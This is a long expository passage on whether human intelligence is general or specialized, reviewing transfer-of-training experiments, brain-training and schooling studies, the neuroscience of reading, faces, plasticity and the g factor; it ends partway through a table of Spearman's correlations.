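In the nineteenth century, many teachers believed that studying Latin or geometry strengthened the whole mind. Thorndike and Woodworth tested this idea on much simpler skills in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). Six people guessed the areas of variously shaped pieces of paper, then practised on rectangles alone for a thousand trials or more, checking the true area after each guess. By the end, their average errors on the rectangles were between 0.4 and 4 square centimetres. On triangles, circles and other shapes of similar size, their errors were still between 5 and 21 square centimetres, and two of the six had got worse.

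One person did improve greatly on the other shapes. He had noticed during practice that he tended to guess too low, and he corrected for this with every shape. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads only when two tasks share "identical elements", such as this habit of correcting low guesses. They described the mind as "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations."

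In another experiment, Thorndike and Woodworth had people mark certain kinds of words on a printed page. After about 250 minutes of marking English verbs, one person was 30% faster and made half as many errors. When he marked other parts of speech, he was only about 4% faster, and his errors rose from 15 to 50.

These were small experiments, and Thorndike and Woodworth called them rough. They also pointed out that they had measured only how well people did on the second task, not how quickly they could learn it. Someone who has practised one task might be no better at another on the first day but improve faster from then on.

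Chess is a well-known example of how specific a skill can be. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed positions for five seconds each to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. For positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

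Chase and Simon attribute the master's advantage to seeing familiar groups of pieces, which they call chunks. If people can hold about five items in mind for a short time, and each item is a group of four or five pieces, a master can remember more than 20 pieces with an ordinary memory. A random board has few familiar groups. The experiment had only three players, so it could not detect small differences. Later experiments found that strong players remember slightly more of random positions, but their advantage is much smaller than with real positions.

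### Brain training

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, in which practice improves performance on a similar task, from far transfer, in which it improves performance on a very different one. Someone who practises remembering lists of digits would show near transfer if they got better at remembering lists of letters, and far transfer if their score on a reasoning test rose. Companies that sell brain-training games have often promised far transfer.

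In 2010, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues published a six-week online trial with 11,430 people. Two groups played games that exercised reasoning, memory, attention and similar abilities, while a control group looked up answers to obscure questions. The players improved at every game, but the researchers found no evidence that the gains transferred to unpractised tests, even closely related ones. For example, people who trained their memory could remember an average of three-hundredths of a digit more than before, while the control group gained two-tenths of a digit.

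A short trial could miss benefits that take years to appear. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training* (Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer, 2019) used surveys of 60,222 people to compare those who were already using brain training programs with those who were not. The users had no advantage in working memory, reasoning or verbal ability. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because people may take up brain training when they are worried about their memory.

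*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined the results of many experiments on children and young adolescents. The table gives the average benefit for other mental abilities and school subjects, in standard deviations. One standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ test.

| Training | All experiments | Experiments with an active control group |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | 0.10 (one experiment) |
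| Music | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.05 |

An active control group does some other interesting activity, so its members also have the excitement of something new and may expect to improve. Most of the apparent benefit of training disappeared when researchers made this fairer comparison. Children who trained their working memory still gained 0.44 standard deviations on other memory tasks, an effect called near transfer.

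*Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) describes a larger analysis that also covers adults and video games, with 21,968 participants in 332 samples. The average far transfer was 0.12 standard deviations, or about two IQ points. It fell to zero when the analysis included only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The differences between kinds of training were no larger than chance would produce.

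In 2019, 48 specialists objected that each kind of training is different, so averaging them makes little sense. Gobet and Sala reply that this is a hypothesis and that their analysis tested it. Another team found that active and passive control groups perform about equally well, which would make the uncorrected figure more believable. Gobet and Sala object that this team counted some experiments more than once and mixed near transfer with far transfer. Even if the critics are right about control groups, two IQ points is a small effect.

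### What schooling improves

Unlike brain training, school seems to raise IQ scores. Children who stay in school longer have higher scores, but this could be because children with higher scores choose to stay. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets covering 615,812 people, using only studies that tried to separate the two explanations.

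| People compared | IQ points per extra year of school |
|---|---|
| Those with similar test scores in childhood who later had more or less education | 1.2 |
| Those affected and unaffected by a change in the law on compulsory schooling | 2.1 |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

Changes in the law are probably the best evidence, because the pupils did not choose the extra schooling. In the 1960s, for example, Norway added two years of compulsory schooling, at different times in different districts. Researchers compared young men's scores on the army's test for conscripts, and estimated a gain of 3.7 points per year of school. Across all the studies of this kind, the gains did not appear to fade with age.

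The figure of 5.2 is less reliable as a measure of lasting change. The children were about ten years old on average, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that followed such children into adulthood. Many of the tests also covered material that schools teach directly. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others.

*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* examines a different problem with the figure of 1.2. Suppose two eleven-year-olds both score 110, but one was lucky and the other unlucky, and accurate scores would have been 105 and 115. The second child is more likely to go to university and to score higher as an adult. A researcher who trusts the childhood scores will credit the whole difference in their adult scores to university. When the model allows for this kind of error, the apparent effect of higher education shrinks.

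Schooling might raise test scores by increasing a general ability that people use on every test, or by improving many particular skills. Researchers usually measure general ability by the g factor, a single statistical factor that accounts for much of the variation shared by people's scores on different mental tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not determine which explanation was right because few of the studies they analyzed had measured g.

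*Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) used data from 1,091 people who took an intelligence test at age 11 and ten different tests at 70. If education had worked by raising general ability (g), it should have improved scores on each test in proportion to how strongly that test depends on g. A model in which education improved certain skills directly and left g unchanged fitted the data better.

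This result comes from one group of people, and an effect on g could still appear in others. But it would explain why school succeeds where brain training fails. A school year contains perhaps a thousand hours of lessons in many subjects, while a course of brain training might last 20 hours. If each lesson improves only a few closely related skills, years of varied lessons could still raise the total on a test that samples many of them. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, a review, adds that school knowledge might give people better strategies for unfamiliar reasoning problems.

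### How the brain learns to read

This evidence shows that a learned skill is usually specific, but not how many different skills people can learn. Reading is a good test because it cannot have an evolved mechanism of its own. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026) notes that literacy became widespread only in the past few hundred years.

Even so, everyone who reads fluently has a patch of the brain that responds strongly to written words. This patch, called the visual word form area, is on the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back. In 1892, the French neurologist Jules Déjerine described a patient, Monsieur C., with damage to this part of the brain. Fernandes and Kolinsky (2015), in *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*, recount that the patient could no longer read but could still write.

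Reading has several of the features that Fodor attributed to modules. It is fast, it has its own circuits, brain damage can remove it while leaving other abilities intact, and a skilled reader cannot look at a familiar word without reading it. Yet nobody is born able to read. This supports Buller's suggestion that the brain develops specialized circuits as it needs them. Finding a specialized circuit in an adult therefore does not show that the circuit evolved for its current function.

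The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has proposed that a cultural invention such as writing must take over brain circuits that evolved for something similar, a process he calls neuronal recycling. In his view, reading uses circuits that evolved to recognize objects. These circuits keep some of their original properties, which makes some things harder to learn. For example, the visual system treats mirror images as the same object, because a tiger is equally dangerous whether it faces left or right. This makes it harder to tell b from d, which many children confuse when they start to read.

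In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times each, before and during their first year of school, as they learned to read. A brain response to written words appeared within months. It developed in areas that had responded weakly to pictures of tools, and those areas kept that response while gaining a stronger one to words. Reading seems to have developed in parts of the brain that were not yet committed to much else.

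Adults can make this change too. In 2010, Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults, including some who could not read and some who had learned only as adults. The visual word form area responded more strongly to text in better readers, including those who had learned late. *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* notes that the same area responded less to faces in people who could read. Dehaene's team speculated that learning to read might therefore make people slightly worse at recognizing faces. The children's responses to faces did not decline, which gives less reason to worry.

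Readers and non-readers may also differ in wealth, health or schooling, so differences between their brains may not be due to reading. Teaching people to read and scanning them before and after avoids much of this problem. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, did this with adults in India. After six months of lessons, activity in the visual cortex was more closely coordinated with activity in deeper parts of the brain that help direct attention and eye movements.

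Researchers still disagree about exactly how visual circuits change when people learn to read. But recycling partly supports both the view that intelligence is general and the view that it is specialized. People can learn a skill for which they have no evolved mechanism, but perhaps only if they have an older mechanism that does something similar enough.

It is less obvious which older mechanisms would suit some other modern skills. Solving an equation means following rules about symbols that may not stand for anything in particular. Pilots flying through cloud have to learn to trust their instruments over an evolved mechanism, because the balance organs of the inner ear can signal that the aircraft is level when it is banking steeply. Programmers have to predict what a machine will do when it follows instructions without common sense.

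### Specific skills and a wide range

A person could learn a wide range of skills even if far transfer is weak, meaning that learning one skill does little to improve unrelated ones. Suppose a woman learns to read, play the violin, fly a plane and program, and none of these skills helps her with the others. She has still learned four very different things that evolution did not prepare her for.

Training experiments test whether practice increases a person's general ability, not whether the person has any. Playing basketball does not make people taller, but being tall helps them play. Similarly, general ability might help people learn chess even if playing chess does not increase it. Sala and Gobet found that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of mental ability, and that better players tend to score higher still. They think this is because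 people with more ability are more likely to take up chess and do well at it.

Weak transfer limits how much any one person benefits from being able to learn a wide range of skills. If every skill needs its own years of practice, nobody can learn more than a small fraction of the skills people are capable of learning. The woman in the example could have become a surgeon or a translator, but she could not have learned surgery, translation, the violin, flying and programming all to a professional standard.

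The training experiments would be more relevant if they measured how quickly people learn something new, which is how Chollet has defined intelligence since 2019. Thorndike and Woodworth recognized in 1901 that their experiments had not tested this. Most later experiments also tested people right after training and did not teach them a new skill.

### Could anything refute the claim of narrowness?

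Goldfeder and colleagues claim that people adapt well only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address." Whether this is true depends on which tasks that range includes. If it includes only tasks that our ancestors performed, reading is outside it and the claim is false. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that reading is inside because it uses circuits that evolved for recognizing objects, and because people invented letters that suit those circuits. The evidence for neuronal recycling makes this reply reasonable. But if algebra, flying and programming are inside for the same reason, the range includes most of what people have ever seriously tried to learn, and "narrow" describes it poorly.

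It would be worse to define the range as whatever tasks people manage to learn, because no observation could then refute the claim. That definition would also be circular, which is the fault Goldfeder and colleagues find in other people's definitions of generality.

Besides chess, they consider composing a symphony like Beethoven to be beyond people, but Beethoven's own symphonies show that a person can do it. They also say that many animals can do things that people cannot do at a high level, such as echolocation, which is finding objects by their echoes. Some blind people echolocate by clicking their tongues, and in 2021 researchers at Durham University reported teaching the basics to blind and sighted adults in ten weeks.

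People may still fail to reach "a high level" at echolocation, since no human echolocator could catch a moth in the dark as a bat does. But being worse than the best animal or machine at a task does not show that the task is outside the evolved range. Human evolution favoured running, and a cheetah still runs much faster than any person.

To test the claim, researchers would have to choose the tasks in advance and predict which ones people will fail to learn. They could ask independent judges to rate how closely each task resembles something Stone Age people did. They would also need to make the tasks equally complicated, since a task can be hard just because its rule is long. If human ability is narrow, people should learn the tasks least like Stone Age activities much more slowly, or not at all, even when the rules are equally short.

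Two existing experiments come close to this. In 2000, the psychologist Jacob Feldman reported that the difficulty of learning a made-up category depends largely on the length of the shortest rule that defines it. We would expect this of a learner with a general preference for simple patterns, although his categories used shapes that were easy to see. In 2014, Michelle Moore, Julie Fiez and colleagues taught adults to read an alphabet in which 35 photographs of faces stood for the sounds of English. The result shows that people can learn to read symbols that do not look like letters, but someone who thinks human intelligence is specialized could point out that people evolved to recognize faces.

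LeCun's story of the infant with a scrambled optic nerve suggests a better test, and researchers could run a harmless version with adults. They could show volunteers simple shapes on a grid of 400 squares, with the squares rearranged in the same random way every time. A small program could learn from examples to tell the shapes apart. If volunteers were still guessing after several hundred hours of practice, LeCun would have good evidence that human vision is narrow. If they also failed when they could use pencil and paper to work out where each square had moved, he would have evidence that human intelligence as a whole is narrow.

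## Brain studies: specialized regions, shared networks and plasticity

Experiments on learning can show which skills people can learn, but not whether they learn them all through one mechanism or through many. Brain studies provide more direct evidence on this question, so they matter most for the claim that the mind is modular.

Imaging shows which parts of the brain are active during a task. The usual method, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), detects the extra oxygen-rich blood that flows to more active neurons. A region could be active without contributing to the task, so researchers also study people with brain damage (lesions). If people who lose a region also lose an ability, the ability probably depended on that region. Neither method shows whether the region was bound to take on that function. To find out, researchers study brains that have received unusual input since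 early in life because of blindness, deafness or, in animals, surgery.

### A region for faces

In 1997, Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun scanned 15 people as they looked at photographs of faces and common objects. In 12 of them, a patch of the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, responded more strongly to the faces. Kanwisher's team called this patch the fusiform face area. *Gender differences in hemispheric asymmetry for face processing* reports that about half the people had this response only on the right side and the rest had it on both.

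They then tested some simpler explanations. The patch responded more to faces than to scrambled versions of the same images, so light and shade could not explain the result. It also responded more to faces than to houses or hands, so it was not reacting to just any set of similar objects or any part of the body.

Later evidence suggests the face area contributes to what people see. In 2012, Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed a weak current through electrodes over the area in a man being treated for epilepsy. He said his doctor's face had turned into somebody else's, while other things in the room looked much the same.

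Researchers still disagree about what the face area is for. Isabel Gauthier and Michael Tarr think it distinguishes similar members of any category a person knows well, and that faces are the category everyone knows best. To support this view, *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* cites stronger responses in the area among people with expertise in cars, birds, chess and Digimon characters. People who learned to tell apart "greebles", artificial objects made for experiments, showed the same effect. But greebles may look enough like faces to activate the area even without expertise, a possibility that *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* examines.

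More recent modelling links the area closely with faces. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, researchers fitted separate artificial networks to the recorded responses of different visual areas. The network fitted to the face area identified faces better than the others did. This supports Kanwisher's view but does not refute Gauthier and Tarr's, because years of looking at faces would also tune an all-purpose expertise area to them.

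### Double dissociations

The patient R.M. could solve card problems about safety but had trouble with ones about cheating. But a patient might lose one ability and keep another just because the lost ability is more demanding, so any damage would affect it first. Researchers can rule this out by finding a double dissociation, in which a second patient shows the opposite pattern of lost and kept abilities.

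Two patients, known as P.S. and C.K., show a double dissociation between recognizing faces and recognizing objects, meaning that each has trouble with one but not the other. P.S. has been unable to recognize familiar people by their faces since a head injury in 1992, but she recognizes objects normally. C.K. struggled to recognize everyday objects after a road accident, yet he was as good with faces as other people. When researchers showed him paintings by Giuseppe Arcimboldo, who composed portraits out of fruit and vegetables, he saw the faces but not the vegetables. If a single system recognized both, and faces were harder to recognize than objects, damage to that system could explain P.S.'s impairment but not C.K.'s.

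The case of P.S. also shows why researchers need both imaging and lesion studies. Her right fusiform face area is intact and still responds to faces in the scanner, but she cannot recognize them. The damage is in other areas that normally work with it, so recognizing a face must depend on several regions.

A double dissociation shows that two abilities rely on at least partly different brain tissue, but that tissue may have become specialized through learning, as happens with reading.

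### Thinking without language

The language network is a group of regions in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left side, that respond more to sentences than to lists of nonsense words. In 2011, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues found that these regions responded little or not at all when people did arithmetic, held information in memory or listened to music.

Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested whether people need the language network to do arithmetic by studying three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. The men could no longer use grammar to work out who did what to whom in a sentence such as "The boy chased the dog". But they could still solve both 12 − 5 and 5 − 12, where the order of the numbers matters, and sums with brackets. One of them had also done well in earlier tests of reasoning about causes and about other people's beliefs.

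The men's results suggest that brackets and sentences do not rely on a single mechanism in adults, even though both require a person to keep track of how smaller parts fit into a larger structure. However, all three men had used language normally for decades before their injuries, and they may have needed language to learn arithmetic.

### The multiple-demand network

Faces and language have regions of their own, but John Duncan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, has found that many kinds of difficult task activate much the same regions, which he calls the multiple-demand network. It includes parts of the frontal lobes, a groove in each parietal lobe called the intraparietal sulcus, and part of the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. The tasks that engage it include tests of working memory, of holding back a response and of switching attention, according to *Fluid Intelligence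 Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*.

Duncan thinks that the network breaks a task into steps and assembles the information needed for each step. To find the missing shape in a pattern, for example, someone might compare outlines, remember the answer, then ignore the outlines and compare shading. According to *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, activity in these regions increases as people receive more instructions for a new task. People with major frontal damage sometimes understand a rule but fail to follow it.

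One objection to this evidence is that fMRI is coarse. Each point in a typical scan contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two tasks could activate the same point while using different cells. Recordings from monkeys make this less likely, because single neurons in the corresponding regions change what they respond to depending on what the current step of a task requires.

Lesion studies connect the network with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems where earlier knowledge is little help. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (2018), studied 80 people with lasting brain damage. The team had reported in 2010 that the amount of frontal or parietal damage in these same patients predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, while the amount of temporal damage did not. But multiple-demand and language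 regions lie side by side in the frontal lobes, so damage to either could have caused the loss.

To separate them, the researchers scanned healthy volunteers and mapped each network by recording the share of volunteers with activity at each point in the brain. They then gave each patient a damage score for each network by adding up the shares at the damaged points. For example, damage at a point where 60% of volunteers used the language network would add 0.6 to the patient's language score.

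The researchers measured fluid intelligence with puzzles about shapes and letters, and compared each patient's score with an estimate of their score before the injury. They also asked patients to name as many words as they could that begin with a given letter, and adjusted this verbal fluency score for fluid intelligence. In the table, a negative correlation means that patients with more damage did worse.

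| | Multiple-demand damage | Language damage |
|---|---|---|
| Change in fluid intelligence | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| Verbal fluency | 0.17 | −0.28 |

This is a double dissociation between groups rather than between two patients. The effects are modest, since a correlation of −0.30 means multiple-demand damage accounts for about 9% of the variation in fluid intelligence loss. The study also excluded people with obvious aphasia, so it provides little evidence about the most severe language damage.

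The estimates of patients' earlier ability are also uncertain, because they relied partly on how well patients could read unusual words after the injury. If language damage impaired this reading, the researchers would have underestimated the patient's earlier ability and missed part of the loss. Varley's patients make it less likely that this explains the whole result. Woolgar and colleagues also cite findings that many people with severe aphasia keep several kinds of complex thought.

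A larger lesion study, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, produced a different map. It used patients' scores on a test in which people complete patterns of geometric figures. The crucial regions were mostly in the right frontal lobe, with only a weak contribution from the parietal lobe, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain Area Necessary for Fluid Intelligence Identified*. The two studies used different tests and different ways of mapping damage, so they do not settle which parts of Duncan's network people need. Both found that frontal damage can impair reasoning about unfamiliar material.

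These findings fit massive modularity less well than they fit Fodor's original proposal that central thought is not modular. The multiple-demand network works on any kind of content, so it is a module only in Barrett and Kurzban's looser sense.

### One intelligence or several?

In *Fractionating Human Intelligence* (2012), Adam Hampshire, Roger Highfield, Beth Parkin and Adrian Owen argued that even the shared multiple-demand regions divide into parts. They scanned 16 people doing 12 mental tests and found two networks within these regions, one most active in tests of short-term memory and the other in tests of reasoning. A third network, outside these regions, was most active in verbal tests.

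The researchers also had results from about 44,600 people who had taken the same tests online. A statistical analysis of the scores gave three factors that matched the three networks. Hampshire and his co-authors thought this removed the need for a single general ability. If one test depends mostly on memory with a little reasoning, and another mostly on reasoning with a little memory, a person with a good memory will tend to do well on both. Scores on the two tests will therefore rise and fall together even if the two networks have nothing in common.

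Two replies appeared in 2014. Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and Beth Visser reanalysed the published correlations between the tests and found that a model with a general factor above several narrower abilities fitted better than one in which each test blended three unrelated abilities. Richard Haier and colleagues criticized the statistical methods and thought 16 people were far too few to support such a strong conclusion about the brain. Hampshire's team defended its analysis.

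Hampshire returned to the question with a larger group. In *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* (2021), Soreq, Violante and colleagues trained a program to identify which of 12 tests a person was doing from the pattern of activity across brain networks. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 8.3% by chance. Tests on which people's scores were similar also produced similar patterns.

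This is good evidence that each test uses its own mixture of brain resources. But the mixtures overlap, and a defender of general intelligence could say that it lies in the overlap. Brain scans alone are unlikely to settle the dispute, because it is partly about which statistical model of the scores to prefer.

### Intelligence and the whole brain

Aron Barbey, a cognitive neuroscientist, thinks general intelligence comes from the way the whole brain is connected, and that it is a mistake to look for it in any one region or network. *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026), a study from his group, tested this idea on brain scans of 831 healthy young adults. The connectome is the complete map of the brain's connections.

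The researchers found that the g factor was related to connections across many networks and relied on weak links between distant regions. It also involved regions that help steer activity elsewhere in the brain, and depended on a small-world arrangement, in which most regions connect mainly to their neighbours, but a few long links let a signal reach any region in a small number of steps.

Fiona Molloy, Chandra Sripada and colleagues reached a different conclusion about small-world arrangements. Petrova (2026), in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*, reports that they analysed resting brain scans of 5,937 children aged nine and ten. General ability had no meaningful relationship with any of nine measures of the whole brain's organization, including how efficiently signals could cross the brain and how closely it resembled a small world. But 15 of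 16 measures of how individual regions connect did predict ability. The pattern was much the same in 847 adults.

Those adults came from the Human Connectome Project, which also supplied Barbey's data, so the disagreement probably has more to do with methods than with the people studied. Barbey's group modelled anatomical connections and brain activity together, while Molloy's group used activity alone. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory*, an earlier analysis of four datasets from more than 2,000 people, also found no link between g and whole-brain efficiency or small-world organization. It found no region whose connections were related to g in all four datasets.

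Research on anatomical connections gives more consistent results, but the effects are small. Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *General cognitive function and the brain’s structural connectome*, analysed brain scans of 38,824 people aged 26 to 84. People with higher g scores tended to have more connections in 72 of the 85 regions studied. Someone one standard deviation above average on a measure of connections across the whole network would typically be about 0.18 standard deviations above average in g, which is less than three IQ points.

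Part of the association between a region's connections and g may reflect brain size, because larger brains have more connections. When Buchanan and colleagues adjusted for the size of each region, the average association fell from 0.10 to 0.03.

Family background may account for even more of the results in children. In *Patterns of brain-wide associations reflect socioeconomics* (June 2026), Marek and colleagues compared children's brain scans with their test scores and living conditions. The link between IQ and the brain largely disappeared once they controlled for socioeconomic status, according to Mesa's *IQ's link to brain structure, function in children may be a mirage* (2026). The Mallinckrodt Institute of Radiology's *Socioeconomic Factors Have Lasting Effects on Child Brain Development* suggests that stress and poor sleep could be part of the reason. But parents' education and income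 may partly reflect abilities that their children inherit, so controlling for family background could remove a real connection between intelligence and the brain along with a false one.

All of these studies concern differences between people, so they give only indirect evidence of how any one mind works. People could share a general mechanism for reasoning that varies too little to show up in a comparison of their scans. Similarly, if every car in a race had the same engine, the differences in speed would come from the tyres and the drivers, and someone who studied only those differences might conclude that engines were unimportant.

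### Rerouted senses

Specialized regions of the adult brain may owe their specialization to the signals they received rather than to an inborn function. Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested this in newborn ferrets by surgically redirecting nerve fibres from the eye to the part of the brain that normally relays signals from the ear. The ferrets' auditory cortex therefore developed with signals from the eye.

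In the adult ferrets, the rewired auditory cortex had come to resemble the visual cortex in several ways. It contained patches of neurons that responded to lines at particular angles, and its internal connections looked more like those of visual cortex than of normal auditory cortex. In a later experiment, the team trained ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The animals could detect lights through the rerouted pathway but lost most of this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

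Many neuroscientists have taken such results to mean that the cortex can do almost any job if it receives the right input early enough. Makin and Krakauer (2023) disagree in *Against cortical reorganisation*, arguing that a region has reorganized only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a computation it does not normally perform, and thereby changes what the animal can do. The ferrets had new input and new patterns of response. But noticing a light requires only detecting a signal, which auditory cortex does anyway, and the training did not test whether the animals used the neurons that responded to angled lines.

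Sur's team had suggested that the main sensory areas all carry out similar operations on whatever input they receive. Auditory cortex is therefore specialized in that it normally processes sound, but its circuits are general enough to process visual input too.

The ferret experiments do not settle LeCun's question about the infant with a scrambled optic nerve. The surgery sent visual signals to the wrong place but kept them roughly in their normal spatial order, and in 1990 the team found an orderly map of the visual world in the rewired cortex. In LeCun's example the spatial order is random, which may be much harder to learn from.

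### Blindness, deafness and amputation

In people who have been blind since birth, parts of the visual cortex become active when they read Braille, listen to complex sounds or understand sentences. In one experiment, researchers briefly disrupted the back of the brain with magnetic pulses while blind people read Braille, and the readers made twice as many errors. Marina Bedny has argued from such findings that areas of the cortex are "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning they could take on many unrelated functions.

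Makin and Krakauer doubt that the effect of these pulses on blind people's Braille reading shows that the visual cortex processes touch. The pulses interfered with reading more when aimed at the visual cortex than at the area that processes touch from the reading hand, which is odd if the information comes in through the fingers. The effects of a pulse can also spread to other regions. In a later experiment, pulses over the visual cortex impaired blind people's understanding of words, so the errors in Braille may have had nothing to do with touch.

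Some researchers think that blindness mostly strengthens abilities that the visual cortex already has. For example, in sighted people, one visual area responds to pictures of bodies. When blind and sighted people felt moulds of hands and of other objects, this area responded more to the hands in both groups. Reading Braille by touch also activated the brain's word-reading area in sighted people who had learned it. In these cases, each region seems to perform its usual function with information from a different sense.

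Surgeons have removed dense cataracts from children as old as 12 who had been blind since birth, and the children could see something immediately. They were even susceptible to visual illusions that depend on perspective. This suggests that their visual cortex had not switched to another function, because it should then have had trouble switching back. However, some light may have reached their eyes before the surgery, which would have helped their visual systems develop.

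Deaf cats provide a more direct test, because researchers can briefly switch off part of a cat's brain by cooling it. One region of the auditory cortex helps hearing cats locate sounds. When researchers cooled this region in cats that had been deaf since soon after birth, the cats could no longer locate things by sight on one side. Cooling it in hearing cats did not affect their vision. In the deaf cats, the region had evidently begun to handle sight, but its job was still to locate things. The deaf cats also needed their visual cortex for the task, so the auditory region added to the visual cortex's work but could not replace it.

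Language can move from one side of the brain to the other. Some children who have a stroke in the left hemisphere around the time of birth go on to speak normally, using areas on the right that correspond to the usual language areas on the left. Makin and Krakauer point out that these right-hemisphere areas are already somewhat active in most people's language, so they may only be doing more of what they did before. Many children never recover fully from an early stroke, which would be surprising if any healthy part of a young brain could take over from a damaged one.

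The adult brain may be even more stable. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) studied three people who were about to lose an arm. *Pandora's Box* reports that the brain's map of the missing hand was still there up to five years after the amputation. Earlier researchers had thought the neighbouring area for the face would take over the space.

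Makin and Krakauer set a high standard for reorganization, and they disagree with Bedny partly about what should count as a new function. But even their explanation limits how specialized the cortex can be. If a visual area can recognize a hand by touch, or an auditory area can locate something by sight, neither is tied to the sense it usually serves. Each seems to specialize in a type of computation.

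### Where the face area comes from

Kanwisher's face area might be inborn, or it might develop because babies see so many faces. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues tested the second possibility with monkeys, which also have face areas. In a 2017 study, they raised several monkeys without letting them see a face, so their caretakers wore welding masks. These monkeys did not develop face areas, but they did develop areas that responded to hands, which they saw often.

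The monkeys' brains apparently needed experience of faces, but that experience may not have to be visual. In 2020, Apurva Ratan Murty, Kanwisher and colleagues scanned people blind from birth while they felt 3D-printed models of faces and other objects. The faces produced a stronger response than the other objects in about the same place as the face area of sighted people.

The response in blind people suggests that a face area doesn't depend only on seeing faces. Existing connections to other parts of the brain, such as those involved in social life, may help determine where it can form. Both results would make sense if inborn wiring sets the location and experience does much of the specializing.

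### Specialization in artificial networks

Researchers can choose exactly what is built into an artificial network. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, including Kanwisher, used this control to test whether a network would process faces and objects separately without being designed to.

Researchers trained two artificial neural networks of the same design, one to identify people from their faces and the other to name objects. Each was much worse at the other's task, so the features that are good for recognizing faces must be less useful for recognizing objects. The researchers then trained a third network on both tasks. It had a single set of units, and the training did not dictate how to share them between faces and objects. It did about as well on each task as the network trained only for that task.

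The researchers tested how the network managed this by switching off the units that mattered most for faces, then those that mattered most for objects. In the later stages of processing, removing the face units harmed face recognition far more than object recognition, and removing the object units had the opposite effect. P.S. and C.K. show the same pattern, but the network's history is completely known. "We didn’t build anything face-ish into our network," Kanwisher said in MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*. In the early stages, the network used mostly the same units for both tasks.

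Cosmides and Tooby argued for massive modularity partly on the grounds that different problems need different solutions. The result supports that claim, because the third network developed separate machinery for faces and objects. But it weakens their conclusion that natural selection must have supplied the separate mechanisms. The network developed them from examples through a general learning method, which repeatedly made small adjustments that reduced its errors.

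However, the researchers had decided in advance that there were two tasks and gave the network the correct answer to every example, which is far more help than a baby gets. They also designed the network to process images. The experiment therefore shows that a face area could arise through learning, but evidence that one does must come from studies of brains, such as Arcaro's.

Learning doesn't always produce specialized parts, even in a network already divided into modules. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) trained simple networks of two or more connected modules under different conditions. The modules took on different jobs only when the environment had features that could be separated from each other, and did so more readily when the network had few resources. The brain also has limited energy and space, so it may be under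 similar pressure.

Specialized parts also appear in networks that learn things other than vision. *A tale of two lexica* describes a similar effect with spoken words, and cites work by Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues on a network that learned 20 tasks involving memory, decisions and other mental operations. Clusters of units came to specialize in particular operations, and tasks that required the same operation shared a cluster. A single learning process had produced specialized parts that were useful for several tasks, much like those Duncan describes in the multiple-demand network.

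## The g factor: how it is found and what it predicts

Networks that learn many tasks can develop parts that several tasks share. If human brains are similar, a person whose shared parts work well should do well at many different tasks. Long before they had brain scanners, psychologists found that people who score above average on one mental test tend to score above average on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. This finding, known as the positive manifold, is the main psychological evidence against the claim that human intelligence consists of unrelated abilities.

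### Spearman's schoolchildren

The English psychologist Charles Spearman wanted to know whether children who did well at school also had sharper senses. In *General Intelligence*, Spearman (1904) describes testing the 24 oldest children at a village school near his house for the smallest differences they could detect in pitch, brightness and weight. At a preparatory school for boys, he tested the pupils on pitch and obtained their rankings in music and four school subjects, adjusted for age.

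He compared the results using correlations. To calculate the correlation between two tests, researchers express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below that test's average, multiply each person's two scores together, and average the products. Someone above average on both tests, or below average on both, adds a positive number, and someone above on one and below on the other adds a negative one. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores match perfectly and around 0 if they are unrelated. If it is 0.5, people who are one standard deviation above average on the first test are typically half a standard deviation above average on the second.

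These are the correlations from the preparatory school. "English" covers all lessons taught in English, including history and geography.

| | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
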